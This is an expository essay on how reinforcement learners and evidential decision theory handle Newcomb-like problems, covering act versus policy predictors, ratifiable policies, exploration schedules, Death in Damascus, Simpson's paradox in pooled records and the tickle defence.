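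More trials at the start make this lock-in less likely but still possible. With three trials of one-boxing, the chance that all three boxes are empty is 1 in 1,000. Bell and colleagues have to allow for the same possibility when they prove results about what value-based learners can settle on, because bad luck can leave an agent with a low estimate of an act's value if it explores that act only finitely often.

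The uniform prior protects the agent well from getting stuck on two-boxing, even if it never explores on purpose. Before the first round, the agent gives both acts a one-half chance of a full box, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000 and it takes both boxes. It probably finds the opaque box empty, which lowers its probability of a full box after two-boxing to 1/3, and it switches to one-boxing. If it is unlucky and that box is also empty, the two probabilities are equal again, and the extra $1,000 makes it return to two-boxing. Another empty box lowers the probability for two-boxing to 1/4, and the agent goes back to one-boxing. To give up one-boxing for good, it would have to one-box at least eight times and find the box empty every time, which has a chance of about one in a hundred million.

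An agent that relies on averages alone can avoid permanent lock-in by exploring forever, but this costs money. With ε fixed at 0.1, an agent that has correctly learned to prefer one-boxing still two-boxes in a tenth of its rounds, so its average payoff is $820,100 instead of $900,000. It can reduce this cost by exploring less over time. If it explores in round t with probability 1/t, it will never stop trying the less favoured act, but the share of rounds it spends on those trials will shrink toward zero. It will make about seven such trials in the first thousand rounds and about seven more in the next 999,000. An agent that got $0 the first time it one-boxed could therefore two-box for a long time before it tried one box again. One more trial would usually be enough to change its preference, because a single million would raise its average for one-boxing from $0 to $500,000.

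*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) includes endless testing in its definition of rationality. Its agents consider many hypotheses about which option to choose and how much reward it will bring. They keep testing the hypotheses that predict high rewards, and follow those whose predictions prove accurate. These agents also learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem and generally choose as EDT recommends, although they don't calculate conditional expected utilities as in textbook EDT. An agent can therefore learn to one-box without keeping two averages.

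### A simulation with repair robots

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) describes an early simulation in which simple learners face a Newcomb problem with different stakes. An underwater robot must decide whether to repair an oil leak while a partner faces the same decision about a second leak. If the partner repairs, the robot loses 2,000 by repairing and 1,000 by not repairing. If the partner doesn't, the losses are 4,000 and 3,000. The robot loses 1,000 less by not repairing, whatever the partner does, so not repairing corresponds to two-boxing, and a partner that repairs corresponds to a full box.

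Let p be the probability that the partner's act, or the forecast of it, matches the robot's. The expected payoffs are

repairing: −2,000 × p − 4,000 × (1 − p)

not repairing: −3,000 × p − 1,000 × (1 − p)

Repairing and not repairing have equal expected payoffs at p = 0.75. Lewis's threshold, (1 + r)/2, gives the same answer, since the sure saving of 1,000 is half of the 2,000 that the partner's help is worth. Meyer and colleagues' formulas work only if p is the chance that the partner's choice matches the robot's, although they sometimes describe it as the chance that the partner cooperates. If the partner repaired with a fixed probability whatever the robot did, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at every value of that probability.

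The researchers tested a learner that keeps plain averages and one that uses *SARSA*, a standard algorithm. After each payoff, SARSA moves its estimate part of the way towards the sum of that payoff and a discounted estimate of what the next act will bring. Both learners chose by an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. Each simulation ran for 10,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

The SARSA learner settled on not repairing when p was near 0 and on repairing when p was high. When p was near 0.75, it chose more or less at random. The learner with plain averages behaved similarly but came closer to the choices that maximise expected utility.

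At p = 0.75 both acts cost 2,500 on average, so there is nothing to learn. Slightly above that, repairing is better, but by too little for SARSA to detect. At p = 0.76 the advantage is 40. SARSA moved its estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest target at each step, so the estimate depended mostly on the last twenty or so trials of each act, and chance alone would shift it by around 200. The plain average keeps getting more precise for all 10,000 steps, which probably explains why it did better.

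The simulation confirms that these learners find the act with the higher conditional expected payoff, at a threshold far from the usual 0.5005. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the researchers chose the probability of a match and kept it constant, which guarantees that the averages converge.

### Selection instead of memory

One-boxing can also spread through a population without any individual learning. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players from a population of predictors with players from a population of "predictees". Each predictor can observe its predictee's type and uses it to predict the choice. One type of predictee takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes, and evolution favours the one-boxing type.

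The approach is "indirect" because selection here changes what predictees choose only by changing how they calculate. To see how fast it could work, suppose predictors identify types with 90 percent accuracy and each type leaves offspring in proportion to its winnings. One-boxers then multiply about nine times as fast as two-boxers. If they start as 1 percent of the population, they make up 8 percent after one generation, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three.

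Albert and Heiner give a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, such as the choice changing the earlier forecast. But the result depends on predictors being able to tell the types apart. A predictee that looked like a one-boxer but took both boxes would earn $1,000 more than a real one-boxer, and its descendants would take over the population.

Bell and colleagues group this model with Oesterheld's note because, on their reading, both tie success to whatever the agent actually selects, whether that is a type, a policy or an act that the predictor foresees. Their own learners instead assign values to single acts, while the predictor responds to the whole policy. When an agent occasionally tries two-boxing, it therefore finds the opaque box as full as if it had one-boxed, and its average payoffs start to favour taking both boxes.

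## What do learners choose when the predictor reads their policy?

Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability p and makes each choice by a private random draw. A policy predictor knows p but not the result of the draw, so how often the box is full depends on p and not on the choice in any one round.

Bell and colleagues built a general model of such situations, the *Newcomblike decision process*, which extends the Markov decision process by letting rewards depend directly on the policy as well as on the situation and the act. In their motivating example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is. The careful days presumably turn out better, because fewer accidents outweigh slower trips. But if such cars become common and people learn that they always drive carefully, other drivers will start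 cutting in front of them. The daily experiment could not measure this effect, because it tested careful driving only while the policy stayed half and half.

### The best policy uses the worse act

Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has smaller stakes. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. The expected payoffs are

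one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 5 + 10p

Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of p. But the agent one-boxes in a share p of its rounds and two-boxes in the rest, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Always two-boxing earns 5 a round, tossing a fair coin earns 7.5 and always one-boxing earns 10. The best policy is therefore to always one-box, even though one-boxing earns less than two-boxing for any given prediction.

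The two comparisons are consistent because they involve different changes. If the agent raises p by 0.1, the box is full in an extra tenth of the rounds, which gains it 1 a round on average. It also gives up the 5 in an extra tenth of the rounds, which loses it 0.5 a round. If it leaves p alone and happens to one-box today, it loses the 5 and gains nothing, because, given the policy, today's act is independent of the content of the box.

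### Where a value learner can settle

Suppose a value-based learner prefers one-boxing and explores enough that p is 0.9. The box is full in 90 percent of rounds, so one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 14. If the learner keeps this policy long enough, its estimates will reflect the difference and it will switch to two-boxing. This lowers p to 0.1, so one-boxing now averages 1 and two-boxing averages 6, which is still higher. Once both estimates have adjusted to the new policy, the learner's experience gives it no reason to switch back.

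Philosophers call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it chooses is still best given that the agent follows that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to one-box would get 15 by taking both boxes and 10 by taking one. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent known to two-box gets 5 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking one. No mixture of the two is ratifiable, because it sometimes one-boxes when taking both boxes would yield 5 more.

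Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided the learner meets two conditions. It must be *greedy in the limit*, meaning it ends up choosing acts whose estimated values are at or very near the highest. Its estimates must also be accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges, they approach the acts' true values under that policy.

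The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner settles on a policy that sometimes takes act A, although act B would yield more reward under that policy. Because the learner's estimates become accurate, its estimate for B eventually rises above its estimate for A and stays there. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes A with a probability that shrinks to zero, so it cannot have settled on a policy that sometimes takes A. In their Newcomb game, this rules out every policy except always two-boxing.

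Common algorithms such as SARSA meet the accuracy condition if they try every act infinitely often, they adjust their estimates by suitable amounts, and the payoffs change continuously with the policy. The same continuity assumption guarantees at least one ratifiable policy, but there can be several, some much worse than others. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game against an opponent who draws from the same policy as the agent. Both get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable and yields 2, but so are always choosing *b*, which yields 1, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3, which yields only 2/3.

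If the learner eventually stops exploring, the only guarantee is that the acts its policy still takes all have the same value. An act it has abandoned could be better. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including always one-boxing, so an agent can keep one-boxing forever if it stops trying two-boxing early enough. It earns 10 a round, twice as much as the agent that kept exploring and settled on two-boxing.

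A learner that stops exploring may still be unable to settle on the best policy. Bell and colleagues describe another game in which the first act gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², where p is now the probability of taking that act, and the second act always gives 1 less. The best policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and averages a reward of about 0.5 a round. It fails even the weaker test because it mixes two acts of unequal value. A learner that explores forever can settle only on always taking the first act, which gives a reward of −24 a round.

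### A learner that never settles

The theorem leaves open whether a learner converges. An ε-greedy agent that keeps plain averages and explores less over time may not converge, even in the Newcomb game.

Suppose the agent has one-boxed for so long that its average for one-boxing is just under 10. It then tries two-boxing for the first time, finds the box full and gets 15. Since that is higher, it switches to two-boxing. The predictor responds by leaving the box empty, and the agent gets 5 in each of the next two rounds. Its average for two-boxing falls to 10 and then to about 8.3, so it goes back to one-boxing. The next time it explores two-boxing, it gets 15 again, which raises the two-boxing average back to 10.

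In the long run, each payoff of 15 from exploratory two-boxing offsets about one payoff of 5 from two-boxing with an empty box. The agent therefore two-boxes only about twice as often as it explores, and that share shrinks towards zero as exploration fades. It takes one box in nearly every round and earns close to 10, although its policy never converges. The agent profits from misleading averages. Its one-boxing average comes almost entirely from rounds with a full box, while its two-boxing average comes partly from rounds with an empty one. Pooling outcomes from different policies can reverse the ranking of the two acts that holds under each policy.

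If the agent starts out mostly two-boxing, it can get stuck there, as it can against an act predictor. But once stuck, it is unlikely to escape through further exploration, because the box will almost always be empty when it tries one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues also show that when exploration fades and the long-run frequencies of an agent's acts converge, any acts that keep a positive share of the rounds must earn equal rewards when the agent takes them every time. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the agent cannot settle into a pattern where each act keeps a positive share, such as half the rounds. It can settle into either one-boxing or two-boxing in nearly all rounds. So the theorem about convergence does not imply that every value learner will end up two-boxing against a policy predictor.

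### The same payoffs with an act predictor

Now suppose an act predictor fills the boxes and is right with probability c, whichever act the agent takes. Lewis's threshold, (1 + r)/2, is 0.75, because r is the sure 5 divided by the 10 that the opaque box can hold. When c is higher than this, a value learner that keeps exploring learns to one-box, because the opaque box is usually empty when the agent two-boxes, even if it does so only to explore.

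Oesterheld's result that the law of effect leads to EDT relied on each act having a fixed probability of a full box. The agent can change how often it one-boxes without changing those probabilities if the predictor is an act predictor, but with a policy predictor the probabilities change whenever the agent's policy does. An average over past rounds may then reflect a policy the agent no longer follows.

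The outcome also depends on what the learner assigns values to. Suppose it assigns values to whole policies and tries three of them for a long stretch each: never one-boxing, one-boxing half the time, and always one-boxing. Against Bell and colleagues' policy predictor, the average payoffs are 5, 7.5 and 10, respectively. The learner will therefore choose to always one-box. No exploratory trial of two-boxing can mislead it, because it credits each payoff to the policy it was following.

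| | Learner values single acts | Learner values whole policies |
|---|---|---|
| Act predictor, right more than 75 percent of the time | One-boxing | One-boxing |
| Policy predictor | Two-boxing, if it keeps exploring and its policy converges | One-boxing |

Learning about policies is harder in larger problems. An agent with two acts in each of ten situations has 20 act values to estimate but 1,024 policy values, even if it never randomises. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict a policy's expected payoff from its description, which would let the agent generalise from the policies it has tried. They think this would avoid the failure in principle, but leave open how practical it is.

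*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn to predict their own actions together with everything else they observe. If such an agent thinks another agent works much as it does, its own choice is evidence about what the other will do, so it can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues contrast these agents with learners that repeat actions that were rewarded in the past and treat their own policy as separate from the world. They prove that their agents approach a kind of equilibrium, but only if the agents' initial hypotheses include the true account of themselves and their surroundings.

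### What exploration can and cannot reveal

An exploratory act shows the agent what happens when it does something unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would not steal. If the applicant steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer might not foresee the theft or might excuse it as an anomaly. Stealing would then look profitable, even though an applicant who stole regularly would not get the job.

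Labelling exploratory rounds as experiments doesn't by itself solve the agent's problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knew when it was about to explore could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Those rounds may be its only evidence about acts it normally avoids.

Randomising helps only if the predictor cannot reproduce the result. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. A predictor first simulates the agent, and if the simulated agent buys one box, the predictor puts $3 in the other. When the two randomise independently, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average because the agent picks the full box half the time. When the simulated agent's random choice always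 matches the agent's, any box the agent buys is empty, so it should buy neither. But buying neither is not ratifiable, because whatever the agent believes about the simulation, it expects to do better by buying the box the simulated agent is less likely to choose.

### Death in Damascus

In *Death in Damascus*, a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1976, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow and will come for the agent there. The agent therefore wants the prediction to be wrong, whereas an agent who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem wants it to be right.

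Bell and colleagues give the agent 10 if it escapes and nothing if it dies. Death predicts each city with the same probability that the agent's policy assigns to it. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, the expected payoff is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing. The policy as a whole has an expected payoff of 20d(1 − d), which reaches its maximum of 5 when d is one half. In this game, that even mixture is also the only ratifiable policy.

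An ε-greedy learner that explores forever cannot settle on choosing the two cities with equal probability, because it always has a favourite, which it chooses more and more often as ε shrinks. As soon as it favours Damascus, Death is there too. The learner gets almost no reward there, so its estimate for Damascus falls and it switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. If its estimates are plain averages, the symmetry of the two cities makes it divide its time about equally between them in the long run. It then visits each city about as often as the best policy would, but it gets almost no reward because the predictor knows which city it favours in each round.

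*Softmax* learners can do better. With two acts, the odds that such a learner takes the act with the lower estimate are

exp(−difference / temperature) to 1

where the difference is between the two estimates. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly. As the temperature falls, smaller differences lead to strong preferences. If the estimates come close together as the temperature falls, the learner can settle on a stable mixture.

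Bell and colleagues tested this in an asymmetric version in which dying in Aleppo pays 5 instead of nothing. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, Damascus pays 10a on average and Aleppo pays 10 − 5a. These are equal when a is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average payoff of about 6.7. Because this policy is not an even mixture, a learner that reaches it must have moved away from the near-even choices of its high-temperature phase.

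The researchers set the temperature after n rounds to n to the power −α, so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α in a range, and 510,000 for each of a finer set of values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, a cut-off that separates the best policy from always fleeing to Aleppo, which yields 5. The learner reliably reached the mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough. The curve of success rates also had a kink at α = 0.5 that persisted across their experiments.

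An agent that cools quickly can stop testing Damascus while its estimate is still wrong. Under the formula, an agent whose estimates differ by only 0.1 after 5,000 rounds still tries the act with the lower estimate about 22 percent of the time if α is 0.3, but less than once in a thousand rounds if α is 0.5.

Slow cooling does not make the policy converge in every game. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each act equally often, but a softmax learner that gets close to that mixture tends to move away again. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent, when a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In their simulations of that game, ε-greedy agents kept changing the move they chose most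 often, in cycles that grew longer and longer.

### An agent that compares policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that chooses among whole policies. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can hold several models of the world without assigning probabilities to them. It works out each policy's expected payoff under the least favourable model, then follows the policy for which this payoff is highest.

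Their Newcomb game has 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and has an accuracy c between 0.5 and 1. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

(2c − 1)p + (1 − c)

A perfect policy predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and a useless one does so half the time whatever the agent's policy. Each increase in p adds 10(2c − 1) times that increase to the expected content of the opaque box and costs 1 times the increase in forgone sure money. One-boxing is the best policy when

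10(2c − 1) > 1

which means when c is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy pays 5.5.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent always chose the best policy, two-boxing below the threshold and one-boxing above it. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Because the whole game was known, the agent had only one model to consider, and its worst case was the ordinary expected payoff. The agent one-boxes because it compares policies, and an ordinary Bayesian agent that compared them the same way would also one-box.

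Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories in this game, but they did not test any rival agent in it. They argue that a CDT agent would two-box, and they accept that an EDT agent would one-box and earn as much as theirs. Their learning experiments used games whose payoffs did not depend on the policy. In their Newcomb game, a value learner would find two-boxing better by 1 at every p, however accurate the predictor. If it kept exploring and its policy converged, it would end up earning 1 a round against a perfect predictor instead of a possible 10.

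### People who play more than once

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play five rounds of a Newcomb game with real money. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. Participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, and after each round they saw the prediction and their winnings. No system was actually predicting anything, and the announced prediction was always one-boxing for about half the participants and always two-boxing for the others.

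The predictions were therefore fixed in advance and unrelated to anyone's choices. An agent that tried both acts would have found that two-boxing paid $1 more in either group, $4 instead of $3 when the box was always full and $1 instead of nothing when it was always empty. Participants learned this only when the box was always empty. In that group, one-boxing fell over the rounds, to 30.6 percent in the last. When the box was always full, one-boxing stayed roughly stable, and the reported accuracy figures imply that about 49 percent of that group still one-boxed in the last round.

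We would expect this difference if people repeat choices that have earned them money. Someone who one-boxed when the box was always full got $3 and saw a correct prediction each time. Unless they tried two-boxing, they could not tell the fixed forecast from a perfect act predictor. Someone who one-boxed when the box was always empty got nothing, so they had good reason to try two-boxing.

The 30.6 percent is harder to explain. Naito and Shirado note that it is twice the 15.3 percent who one-boxed in an earlier study when a random device filled the box, and conclude that participants kept their faith in the AI despite its repeated failures. But the comparison is loose because participants in the earlier study played only once. Those in the repeated game also didn't know that the forecasts were already fixed. Some might have one-boxed to make the system predict one-boxing in later rounds, which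 would be sensible against a past-play predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a genuine Newcomb problem must exclude any motive to influence later predictions, which probably means that nobody should take part twice. Telling players that every forecast was already fixed would remove that motive and still let them learn.

Participants' stated beliefs do not fully explain one-boxing either. They estimated the AI's accuracy at 57.6 percent on average, and this barely changed over the five rounds. With $1 and $3 at stake, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the estimate is above 66.7 percent. Some participants may have given estimates much higher than the average, but in the largest one-shot study, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates.

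The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds, although the forecasts never changed. It rose because participants two-boxed more often, as predicted. A predictor's success rate is therefore a poor substitute for the learned correlation. If an agent always two-boxes, a constant forecast of two-boxing will be correct every time, even though it does not depend on the agent's choice.

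In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, researchers used participants' mouse movements to predict their decisions in advance with 73 percent accuracy. If an act predictor were this accurate for both choices, one-boxing would pay better than two-boxing at Naito and Shirado's stakes, but not at Bell and colleagues', where the threshold is 75 percent.

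*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes experiments with a related game, the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which four language models play against fixed strategies and against matched copies of themselves. One fixed strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, as the copying predictor does. None of the fixed strategies responds to the model's present choice.

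A matched copy is closer to a policy predictor. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Suppose that in one round both copies cooperate with the same probability p but randomise separately. Cooperating then earns an average of 3p and defecting earns 1 + 4p. Defecting is better at every p, so a learner that valued single acts and ignored later rounds could settle only on defection. The shared policy averages 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 when both always defect to 3 when both always cooperate, so a learner that compared shared policies would choose cooperation.

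## Does evidential decision theory tell the agent to act on its record?

Evidential decision theory uses an agent's *credences*, its degrees of belief when it chooses, whereas a record contains frequencies. In the 100-round record, the box was full in 90% of the rounds where the agent one-boxed and 10% of the rounds where it two-boxed. Whether the agent's credences about today's box should match these frequencies depends on what else it knows.

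Let E stand for everything the agent knows, including its record. EDT uses the credences

P(full | one-boxing & E) and P(full | two-boxing & E)

and at the usual stakes it recommends one-boxing when the gap between them is above 0.001. The agent can copy 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula only if it regards today's round as one more of the same kind. The estimate (k + 1) / (n + 2) assumed this. Statisticians call rounds *exchangeable* for an agent whose credences would stay the same if someone shuffled their order. If today's round is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the agent's credence will follow the frequency as the record grows. But suppose it hears that a new predictor took over this morning. Then 0.9 may be a bad guide, even though every entry in the record is correct.

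An EDT agent must take the new information into account, whereas an agent that follows the law of effect would act as before, because it considers only its average past payoffs.

### Which past rounds count?

People who throw away expensive furniture are probably richer, on average, than people who don't, but that is no reason to throw out a sofa. Someone who knows her bank balance can compare herself with a narrower group, people who have about as much money as she does, and within that group throwing out a sofa is no sign of wealth. Statisticians call the group from which one takes a frequency the *reference class*.

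The agent has to choose a reference class from its own past. It could use all its rounds of one-boxing, only those with the same predictor, or only those in which it was in the same mood and had the same reasons. A narrower class resembles today's round more closely but contains fewer rounds. If the agent sorts 100 rounds by seven yes-or-no features, it has 128 classes, and at least 28 are empty. EDT has no rule for this trade-off. It requires the agent to use all its evidence, and the agent's prior determines how much weight each resemblance gets. Two agents with identical records but different priors can therefore choose differently while both follow EDT correctly.

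The agent is about to choose *because of* its record, which is especially awkward because it may never have done so before. In earlier rounds it may have chosen out of habit, or just to see what would happen.

In Newcomb's Soda, a case Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2010, each subject in a blind trial drinks one of two sodas. The first causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second causes one for vanilla. The subject then chooses an ice cream. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who chooses vanilla will receive $1,000. Suppose half the subjects get each soda, and 90 percent of each group choose the matching flavour. Those who choose chocolate then receive $900,000 on average, and those who choose vanilla receive $101,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem.

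Suppose all those subjects ate whichever flavour they fancied, and a new subject chooses by calculating expected utilities. If the soda has no effect on people who calculate, they will all choose the same flavour whichever soda they drank. Half of them drank the chocolate soda, so for a member of this group chocolate ice cream has an expected value of $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, and EDT recommends vanilla. The correlation found among the earlier subjects doesn't apply to the new subject, who belongs to a different reference class because she calculates.

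EDT gives the opposite advice if the earlier subjects also knew the whole set-up and calculated what to choose. If 90 percent of them still chose the matching flavour, the sodas must have influenced their calculations or overridden them, and the new subject has no reason to think it would be unaffected. So a subject who reads the trial's results also needs to find out what the earlier subjects knew and how they decided.

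An agent playing a long series can partly check whether the boxes stay full once it starts to one-box because of its record. If it finds 90 full boxes in the next 100 rounds, P(full | one-boxing) has stayed high despite the change in its reasons. But EDT's recommendation depends on the difference between that probability and P(full | two-boxing), and the agent gets no new evidence about the second because it has stopped two-boxing. Someone who filled 90 percent of the boxes at random would produce the same results over those 100 rounds.

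The agent could learn more if it sometimes had a good reason to two-box. Suppose the transparent box holds $900,000 on some days. With a gap of 0.8, the expected value of the opaque box is only $800,000 higher if the agent one-boxes, so EDT recommends taking both boxes on those days. If the opaque box then turns out to be empty whenever the agent two-boxes and full whenever it one-boxes, the agent might conclude that the predictor foresees even its calculated choices. But a predictor that only looked at the amount in the transparent box could produce the same pattern.

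Investigating a correlation can also change it. Suppose an agent believes that many others reason exactly as it does, some with the same aims and some with opposite aims. It doesn't know which group is larger, so it doesn't know whether a choice that all of them share would be good news. If 60 percent share its aims and they all investigate, those agents will learn that they are in the majority, and the others will learn that they are in the minority. The two groups will then have different evidence, so each agent's choice will be correlated only with the choices of its own group and no longer with everyone's.

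The same thing can happen with a predictor that forecasts by running a copy of the agent the night before. If the agent analyses its record the next morning and the copy never did, the two may choose differently. The old frequencies remain a good guide only if the copy did the analysis too, or if the analysis doesn't change the choice.

### When the pooled record points the wrong way

Frequencies can mislead even when the predictor has followed the same rule throughout. Against the policy predictor described earlier, an agent that one-boxes with probability p averages 10p in the rounds where it one-boxes and 5 + 10p in the rounds where it two-boxes. Suppose it plays 100 rounds with p = 0.9 and 100 more with p = 0.1, and its results match these averages exactly.

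| | Rounds of one-boxing | Average payoff | Rounds of two-boxing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds with p = 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 100 rounds with p = 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 6 |
| All 200 rounds | 100 | 8.2 | 100 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 within each block, but one-boxing is better by 1.4 over the whole record. This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. It happens because 90 of the 100 one-boxing rounds come from the block in which the box was usually full, while 90 of the 100 two-boxing rounds come from the other block.

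What EDT recommends depends on how well the agent knows its own policy. Suppose it has forgotten which policy it is following today and thinks the two equally likely. One-boxing is nine times as likely under p = 0.9 as under p = 0.1, so if the agent one-boxes it should become 90 percent confident that p is 0.9. Its credence that the box is full given one-boxing is therefore

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

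and the same reasoning gives 0.18 for two-boxing. These are exactly the frequencies in the pooled record. The gap of 0.64 is above 0.5, the threshold at these stakes, and EDT recommends one-boxing.

If the agent knows that p is 0.9 today, its act gives it no further evidence about the box. Its credence in a full box is 0.9 whichever act it takes, so EDT recommends two-boxing, for an expected 14 instead of 9. If it knows that p is 0.1, EDT again recommends two-boxing, for an expected 6 instead of 1. EDT switches to two-boxing once the agent is more than about 83 percent sure which of the two policies it is following, because the gap between its credence in a full box if it one-boxes and if it two-boxes then falls below 0.5.

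If the agent is choosing p, its probability of one-boxing, EDT recommends p = 1, since that policy earns the most. Suppose the agent adopts p = 0.99 and then reconsiders before each round. Because it knows its policy, EDT values one-boxing at 9.9 and two-boxing at 14.9. If it acts on that comparison, its real probability of one-boxing was never 0.99, and an accurate policy predictor would have known this. An EDT agent therefore does well if it can fix its policy and stop reconsidering. Otherwise, applying EDT to each act gives it no reason to keep the policy that EDT recommended.

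### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that self-knowledge has much the same effect in Newcomb's problem generally. On their view, if an agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its act gives it no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. They hoped to clear EDT of Lewis's charge that it recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it.

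The *tickle defence* takes its name from an imagined agent that feels a tickle exactly when the million is in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, its choice gives it no further evidence about the money. Real predictors don't supply such tickles, but Eells thought a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, a full description of its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a *metatickle*.

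Eells assumed that something in the agent, the common cause, influences both the forecast and the choice. He also assumed that it can influence a rational agent's choice only by giving the agent certain beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in a few lines. Let A be the act, C the common cause and T the metatickle. Eells's assumption is that

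P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

An agent that knows T is certain of it, so for this agent C makes no difference to the probability of A. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so A makes no difference to the probability of C. If the act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about C, it follows that

P(full | A & T) = P(full | T)

for both acts. EDT then gives the million the same weight whichever act the agent takes, and the extra $1,000 decides in favour of two-boxing. In Jeffrey's smoking example, if the gene influences smoking only through a craving, a smoker who has noticed his craving should no longer use 9.3 percent for continuing and 2.5 percent for quitting. He should use one figure for both.

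The gene or brain state might instead influence which decision rule the agent uses. Khan reports that Eells set this possibility aside because the agent believes its training and general make-up affect its rationality far more than the gene or brain state does. That belief is plausible for a gene that makes people enjoy cigarettes, but less so when a predictor may be trying to find out whether the agent follows EDT or CDT.

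A record can be used to check whether the defence applies if it includes the agent's inclinations. Suppose the agent wakes up inclined to one-box on 50 mornings and to two-box on another 50, and follows its inclination nine times in ten. The predictor detects the morning inclination perfectly but has no information about what happens later. The agent one-boxes in 50 rounds and finds 45 full boxes, and it two-boxes in 50 rounds and finds 5. An act predictor with 90 percent accuracy could have produced the same 100-round record of choices and boxes.

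The ten rounds in which the agent went against its inclination distinguish the two predictors. The inclination reader is wrong in all ten, and the box is full each time the agent woke up inclined to one-box and then took both. An act predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the inclination, has a one in ten billion chance of being wrong in all ten. If the agent remembers its inclinations and sees this pattern, EDT recommends two-boxing, because the box's contents follow the agent's inclination whatever it does. If the agent has no record of its inclinations and can't tell what it is inclined to do today, EDT recommends one-boxing based on the same 100 payoffs.

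### Deliberation as a source of evidence

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know its beliefs and desires. Jeffrey held that an agent acts on the credences it has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those it had at the start. His view didn't require a common cause. He thought that an agent that has nearly decided knows nearly as much about the hidden state as it will after acting.

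The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled this. Let x be the agent's credence that it will two-box. As the agent deliberates, x rises if two-boxing currently has the higher expected utility and falls if one-boxing does. The evidence the act provides about the box shrinks to nothing as x approaches 0 or 1, because an agent that is sure what it will do learns nothing from doing it.

This model does not reliably lead to two-boxing. Suppose the gap between the two credences is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), where x is the agent's credence that it will two-box. The gap is 0.8 when the agent is undecided. One-boxing then looks much better, so x falls and the gap narrows. When x reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts have the same expected utility, so deliberation stops. The agent is 99.97 percent sure that it will one-box but can't settle on it. In Skyrms's words, it is "never free of those nagging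 Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts more than 99.97 percent sure of two-boxing will end up certain to two-box.

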